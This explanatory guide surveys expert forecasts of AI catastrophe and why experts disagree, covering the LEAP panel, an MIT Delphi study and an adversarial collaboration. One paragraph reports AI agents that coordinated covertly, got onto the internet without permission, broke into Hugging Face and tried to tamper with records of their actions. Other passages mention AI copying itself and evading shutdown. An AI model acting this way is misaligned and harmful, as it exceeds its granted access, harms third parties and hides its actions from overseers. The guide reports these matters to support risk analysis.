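|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Even the slow scenario assumes progress. In the version the institute used in 2025, AI could by 2030 do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours.

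The institute says the two rows differ roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the rapid figure is about twelve times the slow one. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress adds risk because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before one killed a tenth of humanity.

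Experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause, including war and disease. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median estimate was 15% by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, the median expert attributed about 30% of it to AI.

A conditional forecast leaves open how likely the condition is, so neither row is a forecast of what will happen. Anyone who wants a single number has to weight the rows:

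overall risk = chance of slow progress × risk if slow + chance of rapid progress × risk if rapid

Someone who gives rapid progress a one in four chance, and for simplicity treats everything else as slow, gets 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10%, or 4% by 2100. A full calculation would also include moderate progress. Having a separate figure for each scenario still helps with a sceptical audience. A board member who thinks AI only rearranges what people wrote can reject the rapid scenario and use the experts' figure for slow progress, which is 2% this century rather than 10%. If that board member expects even less progress than the slow scenario describes, the panel has no figure to offer.

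The same survey covered a much smaller kind of disaster, an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050, while superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, with military systems next. Experts gave an even chance that the event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2035, and a one in four chance that it will happen by 2031. Multiplying by the 62% gives rough overall chances of 31% by 2035 and 15% by 2031.

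### A misreported question

The weights in that calculation should also come from experts, and LEAP seemed to supply them. In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. Newcomers still come across the 23% figure, but it is not the chance that the average expert gave to rapid progress.

The survey had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The answers were therefore forecasts of vote shares, not probabilities that each scenario would occur. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* noticed the problem and compared it to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will take 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

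Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to say it happened if it does, and 10% to say so if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the vote is therefore 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. A colleague who expects the panel to split evenly between three scenarios whatever happens would answer 33%, and readers couldn't infer his views on AI from that answer. Some members probably misread the question and gave their own probability of rapid progress, so the published average mixes answers to different questions.

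The institute asked experts to forecast the panel's vote because whether progress was "rapid" is a matter of opinion, so a direct forecast of it would have no right answer to score against. It accepted the criticism, and the paper now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. Uncorrected copies of the paper are still online. The mistake affected one of 18 questions and doesn't change LEAP's other findings, including the table above. But because the 23% is a forecast share of votes, multiplying the 10% by it isn't valid.

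### When the panel expects AGI, and what good it expects

The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a system on sale that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. For the forecast, AGI arrives when more than half of LEAP's members agree that such a system exists.

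The median expert put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The institute's own heading, that experts expect AGI by 2050, omits the assumption, so it would give a minister a slightly stronger claim than the forecast supports. The panel's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (half of 80%), and it reaches 50% only between 2050 and 2065.

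A fixed panel is most useful for tracking change. The eighth wave repeated a question from the first, about where AI will stand in 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's ten-point scale of technological importance. A "technology of the century", such as electricity, is level 8, and the rise of humans is level 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 over nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, though about three-quarters of all participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

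The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, covered the possible benefits of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which killed about 2.5 million people in 2023, to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Experts expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years in the slow scenario and 95 in the rapid one. With rapid progress, they expected rich economies to grow 5% a year in 2050, more than double the recent rate, and people to be about as satisfied with their lives as they are now.

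The panel sees a 10% chance of an enormous catastrophe in the rapid scenario, but it also expects that scenario to save over a million lives a year from three diseases. A briefing that gives only one of these forecasts misrepresents the panel's views.

### The Delphi study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) divides the danger from AI into 24 risks, ranging from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI that pursues its own goals, whereas LEAP's questions about catastrophe treat AI as a single source of danger. The team, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, took 272 experts from 37 countries through three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three.

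For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic, under two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumed that organisations and governments carry on as now and add no new safeguards aimed at AI. "Pragmatic mitigations" assumed that they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for some of the highest-scoring risks.

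| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%, including environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment, and none fell below 5%. The drop is hard to interpret because the researchers described the mitigations in a single sentence, so one expert may have pictured a voluntary code and another a strict law.

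Adding these percentages together would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, which the experts did not estimate. The risks overlap. For example, a biological weapon made with the help of AI belongs in both of the first two rows. Catastrophes are also likely to be linked.

Participants were more divided about priorities than the table suggests. When each expert chose the three risks that worried them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first, with only 27%. The experts agreed more on who should act, rating developers of general-purpose AI and governments as most responsible. They rated users and the general public as most vulnerable.

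The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk. To qualify, panelists needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as one in AI governance or safety, or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The team emailed people on a list it had compiled, asked participants to suggest colleagues, advertised through professional networks and posted a public self-nomination form. It could track responses only for the first two methods, which produced 163 participants from 826 invitations (20%). The remaining 109 participants came through the other two.

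Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do. Participants rated only risks in their own speciality, which could raise the ratings further, since someone who has spent years on cyberattacks probably takes them seriously. This also left some risks with as few as 34 raters. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and the researchers say the bank did not influence the results.

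### How the threshold drives the number

Experts have put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5% from one AI risk and at 0.08% from AI overall. Much of the gap comes from different definitions of "catastrophe". A funder who reads both figures without those definitions could reasonably conclude that experts know nothing.

| Study | What counts | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, harm event | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | To 2050 | 62% (median) |
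| Delphi study, highest-scoring risk | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or a comparable harm to society | To 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| LEAP, global catastrophe | Over 10% of people die within five years | To 2050 | 1% if slow, 5% if rapid (median) |
| LEAP, global catastrophe | Over 10% of people die within five years | To 2030 | 0.08% if slow, 1% if rapid (median) |

The two LEAP rows for 2050 give the most direct comparison, because the same panel answered both questions in the same survey. The panel's forecast was 62% for a threshold of 50 deaths and between 1% and 5% for a threshold of 800 million.

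In the Delphi study, an outcome could also count as a catastrophe without killing anyone. The definition included harms such as the collapse of democracy around the world, and financial losses above $100 billion. The team first set the financial limit at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because estimates of yearly damage from cybercrime already exceeded that. Even the higher limit may not be far above ordinary losses. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, and if AI progress is slow, LEAP's median expert expects $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028. At that rate, losses from 2026 to 2029 would total more than $100 billion. Only some of that crime involves AI, and the Delphi experts may have had something much worse in mind. But Saeri and colleagues accept that some of them may have focused on money because it is the easiest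 harm to count.

The threshold does not explain the whole gap between the two studies. The Delphi figures are means, while LEAP's are medians. Delphi participants had also chosen to work on AI risk, whereas LEAP includes economists and computer scientists who had not. No one has asked both groups about both definitions, so the effect of each difference is unknown.

The public summary of the Delphi study, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, opens with the finding that 18 of 24 risks carry at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, but defines "catastrophic" only further down. It also says that most established risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That comparison is persuasive if a million people might die, but much less so if the catastrophe is a large financial loss, which governments and insurers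 deal with more often.

The staff member with ten minutes could avoid the problem by describing the harm instead of calling it a catastrophe: "One expert panel thinks AI will probably cause an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050. The same panel puts the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by then at 1% to 5%, depending on how fast AI improves."

### The 2022 Persuasion Tournament

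LEAP's threshold of 10% of humanity comes from an earlier project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Superforecasters and specialists on AI, nuclear war, disease and climate made forecasts, argued with each other in teams and then revised their forecasts. The organisers hoped that discussion would bring the two groups' views closer together, but on AI it mostly didn't.

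The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The tournament's estimates of the chance of a catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, with specialists again at the higher end. The institute later brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI risk, in a longer attempt to find out why they disagreed.

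Participants gave these figures before ChatGPT came out, so a briefing should not present them as what forecasters think today. The gap between the two groups may also have been specific to that period. On LEAP, superforecasters and experts agree on most questions. The superforecasters expect AGI three years sooner than the experts do, and they rate the 50-death event as more likely. However, LEAP's experts are a broader group than the tournament's AI specialists, which could partly explain why the gap closed.

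### How the forecasts have done so far

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a check of the tournament's short-term predictions. Specialists and superforecasters had both underestimated AI's progress on three standard tests, which cover competition mathematics, exam questions from many subjects, and questions about long passages of text.

LEAP's members have also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports their late-2025 forecasts of the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The error was smaller than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had between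 them already solved three.

In April 2026 the institute asked experts to forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR, the research group that makes these measurements, put the figure at an hour and a half at the time. The median forecast was about 3 hours 24 minutes. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and while it was still running, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, close to the year-end forecast.

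The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve one, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. The median estimate was 60%, with a quarter of the experts saying 81% or more and another quarter saying 30% or less. In November 2026, mathematicians had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, which AI had helped to produce.

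Forecasters often score a prediction by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened, so lower scores are better. The median expert's 60% scores (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. An expert who said 81% scores 0.04, and one who said 30% scores 0.49. The median forecast was on the right side of 50%, and its score was acceptable.

The timing is harder to excuse, because the experts were estimating the chance of success within about fifteen years and the solution came in just over one year. If the chance was constant over that period, the median expert's 60% implies about a 7% chance of a solution by November 2026. Most of the experts probably expected the chance to rise as AI improved, which would make the implied figure for 2026 even lower.

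In all these misses, forecasters underestimated AI, as respondents to the 2016 survey did with writing and coding. The record is incomplete, because the institute and its critics tend to write about surprises, and most of LEAP's questions have dates in 2030 or later, so nobody can score them yet. The misses also concern AI's performance on tests and in mathematics, where a computer or an expert can check the answer. They are weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts of jobs, growth or drug sales, where companies and regulators affect the pace.

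### What a short-term record shows about rare events

A good record of forecasting AI progress is not enough reason to trust a forecaster's estimate of catastrophe, because a rare event gives almost no feedback until it happens. Suppose a board trusts two experts equally. One puts the chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08%, and the other puts it at 1%. If 2030 ends without a catastrophe, the first expert had given that outcome a 99.92% chance and the second 99%. The board's trust should then shift from 50% each to 50.2% for the first and 49.8% for the second, even though their estimates differed by a factor of twelve.

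The Millennium Prize question is much more informative. A board that began with equal trust in the expert who said 81% and the one who said 30% should now place 73% of its trust in the first. But the board has learned only who was better at predicting results in mathematics. An expert can be right about how quickly AI improves and wrong about whether people will keep control of it, because control also depends on governments, companies and safety methods. A good record does show care with evidence and a habit of giving honest probabilities, which should carry over to other questions, so it is a reason to prefer that forecaster over a confident one whose record is unknown.

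If experts keep underestimating progress, readers of LEAP's catastrophe table should put more weight on the rapid row than the experts did. This raises the overall estimate to at most 10% by 2100, the table's figure for rapid progress. It is not evidence that the 10% is correct, and the true figure for a world of rapid progress could be far higher or lower.

LEAP's experts gave roughly a 15% chance that AI would cause 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. This is probably the first forecast of harm that events can test, but either result would be evidence about a disaster that could be sixteen million times smaller than the one in the table.

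## Why experts disagree and how to report it

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI below 1%, while Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist, has put it at 99%. A board member who hears both figures will want to know why they differ so much. One side may never have heard the other's arguments, or both may know the arguments but expect different things to happen or want different things. A reading list would help only if the disagreement comes from ignorance of the arguments.

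### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested the first explanation with a survey. Field emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, and 111 answered. Most respondents were academics, and a handful researched AI safety. They rated nine statements on a five-point scale, and their answers tended to follow one of two patterns.

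People who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that talk of catastrophe is overstated and that we can always switch off a system that misbehaves. People who expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control were more likely to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field calls these views "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". Many of the correlations between the beliefs in each view are modest, so plenty of respondents must hold a mixture of the two.

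In the headline result, about 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the paper's summary gives 78%). But 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone can think that newspapers exaggerate a danger and still want engineers to take it seriously. A briefer who quotes only the 77% leaves out the 43%, which the board should also know about.

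Field also asked how well respondents knew some basic ideas from AI safety. For instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would find it useful to stay switched on and gather resources, 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The paper's summary wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, when that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Respondents who were more familiar with such ideas tended to be more concerned. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we can always just turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

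Field suggests that some scepticism may reflect unfamiliarity with the research more than disagreement with it. The evidence for this is thin, though a worried briefer would find it convenient. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the word "overstated" was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. And most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship that funded the survey, so they probably knew the vocabulary and shared the concern.

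The survey also included a small experiment. Each respondent read either one of three short warnings about technology or a short magazine article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Opinions barely changed in any group. But a few minutes of reading is a weak test, because respondents might need much longer to take in an unfamiliar argument.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it for eight weeks in April and May 2023 with 22 people. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who were already concerned about AI. Staff at Open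 Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended some of them.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They argued on a private forum and in video calls, where each had to summarise the other's position. The question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive would not count.

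The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, then a new OpenAI model, not because of anything a sceptic had told them.

Ignorance does not explain the disagreement well. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side did. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' list left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. Few board members will spend 80 hours on the subject, though.

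The groups largely agreed about how capable AI will become but disagreed about what would follow. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work.

The sceptics argued that extinction would take many separate failures in a short time, that killing everyone is very hard, and that people would notice early dangers and respond. They saw little evidence that AI systems would aim to harm large numbers of people. The concerned group thought that capable systems would tend to seek power whatever their goals, that nobody knows how to give them reliably safe goals, and that competition would make developers careless. When the organisers asked what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

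Part of the gap was about timing. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%, though this question covered a broader range of outcomes, including the loss of half the population and very low wellbeing. The difficulty of killing the last survivors explained less of the gap than one might expect, since the median estimates of the chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity by 2100 were still 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned group.

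Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of many large mammals. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help much in predicting the future.

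Readers of the online summary argued about that last difference. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the historical record is evidence against the prediction. Another thought this was probably true, but replied that an argument that doesn't persuade a group of proven forecasters probably isn't good enough. That is a fair point, but most research on forecasting skill covers political questions that resolve within two years, which weakens it.

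### What would have changed their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning events before 2030 that would change their estimates of catastrophe. The table gives each group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event happens and if it doesn't. The organisers asked for the "if yes" figures and calculated the "if no" figures from them.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: if yes | Concerned: if no | Sceptics: if yes | Sceptics: if no |
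|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 23% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 6% | 32% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Experts see a theoretical solution to controlling AI's goals | 2% | 24% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 40% | 19% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
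| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% | 17% | 1% | 0.02% |
| The US requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 21% | 21% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If the first event happened, the sceptics would raise their estimate tenfold, but they gave it only a 1% chance, while the concerned group gave it 25%. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as typical, in that theory did not persuade the sceptics but a real demonstration of dangerous abilities would. Even so, they calculated that learning whether the event happens would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

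A single event rarely shifts a consistent forecaster's estimate far, because today's estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone at 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of rising to 1%, since a 10% chance of 1% already averages 0.1% even if their estimate otherwise falls to zero. If a sceptic thinks an event is likely and would raise their estimate tenfold, their estimate should already be higher.

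Answering some popular questions, such as whether the American economy grows by 4% a year or whether AI becomes a party-political issue, would not have changed the median estimate in either group. Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The organisers think this is mostly because a change of mind among trusted peers would signal new evidence. We would also expect this result from Goldman's warning about experts who copy one another.

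One recent event resembles the demonstration the sceptics wanted. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had assigned about 1,200 AI agents to work separately on security tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face to get private information and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. This goes well beyond theory, but the account does not describe the agents copying themselves or evading shutdown, which the forecasting question required.

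This kind of stubbornness is also common outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents on other subjects. About 34% said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said no one had, and 41% said it was complicated. A ten-minute board briefing is unlikely to settle a disagreement that eight weeks did not.

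### Facts, forecasts and values

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied a much larger group of people using existing transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview series, from 2018 to March 2026. Several language models broke each guest's views on AI into a conclusion and the claims supporting it, then compared optimists with pessimists to find where their reasoning first diverged. The researchers sorted these points of disagreement into five types: present facts, forecasts, cause and effect, definitions, and values.

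Of the basic disagreements about existential risk, 40% were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and only 11% about values. Present facts made up a larger share, nearly 39%, of the claims the speakers relied on.

LeCun and Yampolskiy, both guests on the podcast, fit the pattern. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with safety measures keeping up, and expects people to have AI assistants that block harmful AI much as a spam filter blocks junk email. Yampolskiy thinks guaranteeing safety would mean keeping the most complex software ever written free of errors for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure. The gap between 1% and 99% comes largely from disagreement about how suddenly AI's abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a serious mistake.

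The method has limits. One host chose all the guests. Human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 extracted arguments they checked, but this check did not test how well the models classified the disagreements. The models also had to infer over 40% of the value claims, because people tend to leave their values unstated. A more important limit for a briefing is that two people can both call extinction unacceptable and still disagree about how much to give up to avoid a 1% chance of it, which a board has to decide when it divides its money.

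Still, the result agrees with the adversarial collaboration, where unstated values could have emerged over eight weeks. A briefer can fairly tell a board that the experts disagree mainly about what will happen and why, and much less about whether it would be bad.

### Whether institutions set the pace

One of these disagreements bears directly on the work of ministers and legislators: whether governments, companies and courts will have time to react.

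In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than progress in its capabilities will. They still call the technology transformative. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" too. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to rebuild their workshops and retrain their staff around them. A hospital that buys an AI system today still has to test and insure it, train people to use it and decide who is liable when it is wrong.

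This position is strong because it does not require AI to stall. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated what AI can do on tests and in mathematics, but a faster rise in test scores does not make a hospital change its procedures any sooner. If adoption is slow, people can find and fix problems while they are still small. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want a broad set of defences, of which alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) is only one. They consider society's resilience, its ability to absorb and recover from harm, the most neglected.

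Chan and colleagues present the opposing case. Chan's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. They argue that AI may soon do most AI research, which has fewer of the obstacles that slow down hospitals. The work is digital, success is often easy to measure, and a developer can start using a better system almost at once. At Anthropic, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

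Fully automating AI research could start a loop in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do more and better research. Chan and colleagues estimate that with expert-level AI, a single developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of researchers. Leading developers now employ thousands.

New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Economists compare this difficulty with the gains from research using a number called *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is below 1, the difficulty outweighs the gains and progress fades. If it is above 1, each round of improvement comes faster than the last. Estimates for three areas of AI research fall between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

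Several things might hinder the loop. Experiments need computing power, and the limited data available suggest the loop would not take off if experiments had to grow in step with the largest AI systems. Training a new model can take three months or more. Some research tasks may be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues concede all of this and describe the evidence as preliminary and mixed.

AI researchers are divided. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. The company researchers may see more of the evidence, or they may be more inclined to believe in what their employers are building,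 and the interviews cannot show which explanation is right.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the "normal technology" view "unless and until" something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern. Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI might have to wait for laboratory experiments, supply chains and regulators.

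Slow adoption is also more reassuring about some harms than others. It protects jobs, because employers have to reorganise before they can replace anyone. It protects much less against attackers, who don't have to go through procurement, and it can delay defenders. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them out dose by dose.

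Both camps want better evidence on how far AI is speeding up its own development. AI companies hold most of it, and Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring them to report it. A minister could support such a requirement without deciding which camp is right.

### Words, numbers and ranges

Briefers who need to put expert disagreement into words can draw on the long experience of climate scientists. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, uses a fixed vocabulary for probability in its reports. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, and "very unlikely" means 10% or less.

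In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por showed volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each one conveyed. People took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the IPCC intended and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one, even when they had the official definitions to hand. Putting the numbers next to the words brought readers closer to the intended meaning. Budescu and colleagues found the same in 24 countries in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014).

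Describing risk in words causes even more trouble with AI, because people disagree about whether a given number is large. On the IPCC's scale, a 5% chance of extinction is "very unlikely", a phrase that few people would use about a 5% chance of a plane crashing. One of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". A briefer who calls the risk "low" or "serious" has added a judgement that the board should make. Giving the number is safer, along with a comparison such as one red ball in a bag of twenty.

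Speakers can probably admit uncertainty without losing much trust, though many worry that it will make them look weak. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Some participants read a plain figure, for example for unemployment, while others read the same figure with a numerical range or a verbal statement that it was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. A speaker who says "between 1% and 80%" should therefore lose less trust than one who says "there is a lot of uncertainty about this".

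That evidence comes from official statistics, where the uncertainty is about measurement. Audiences may find disagreement between experts harder to accept. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that ranges and margins of error usually did no harm, while reports of scientists disagreeing tended to have negative effects, such as lower trust. Experts do disagree about AI risk, so a speaker still has to say so. Explaining what they disagree about may make the disagreement sound less like ignorance, though none of these studies tested that for AI.

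### Telling people that scientists agree

Climate campaigners often use a simpler message, that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) tested this message on a sample of Americans, who then raised their estimates of how many scientists agree. Those who raised their estimates also tended to become more convinced that climate change is real and more worried about it, and through these changes more supportive of action. The paper therefore calls perceived agreement a "gateway" to the other beliefs.

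Later evidence shows more modest effects. Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, found that the message corrected people's estimates of scientific agreement and slightly increased belief in climate change and worry about it, but did not directly increase support for public action.

The climate message works by correcting a mistake, because many people do not know that scientists agree. On the chance of a catastrophe from AI, experts are divided, and members of the public who think so are right. Using a similar number to persuade them that experts agree would mislead them.

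Evidence that seems to show expert agreement has other problems. Field's 77% comes from 111 respondents, with a response rate of about 10%. It is the share who agreed that researchers should be concerned, which people can believe while thinking the risk is tiny. In May 2023, many leading scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatures show that respected people hold this view, but not what share of the field does, because nobody counted those who read the statement and declined to sign. A board member who is told that experts agree can also quickly find that LeCun disagrees.

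Presenting the debate as LeCun against Yampolskiy would also mislead, because it suggests two equal camps at the extremes. Most of the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys gave answers somewhere between those extremes.

A briefer can still report agreement where it exists, as long as the claim goes no further than the evidence. The sceptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration both expected AI to surpass people at most mental work this century. In Field's survey, only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. These findings don't show that catastrophe is likely, but they are useful to a board that suspects the subject is a fringe concern.

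### One sentence, corrected

Suppose the staff member's draft for the board contains the sentence "Experts say there is a 5% chance AI kills us all." This sentence has at least six faults, although it is short and memorable and has a source.

- "Experts" could mean anyone. These were people who publish AI research, few of whom had thought a great deal about its long-term effects.
- "Say" suggests that they agree, when 5% is only the middle of a wide spread of answers.
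- "There is a 5% chance" sounds like a measurement, but the figure summarises personal judgements.
- "Kills us all" is narrower than the question, which also covered permanent and severe disempowerment.
- The sentence has no date, and the researchers answered in 2023.
- It leaves out everyone who reached a different answer, including the superforecasters and the 85% of invited researchers who did not take part.

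A corrected version needs about 90 words:

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked people who publish AI research how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but more than four in ten said 10% or higher. Only about one in seven of those invited replied. In 2022, forecasters with strong records on world events gave a much lower median estimate of 0.4% for extinction from AI by 2100, though nobody has a track record on questions like this.

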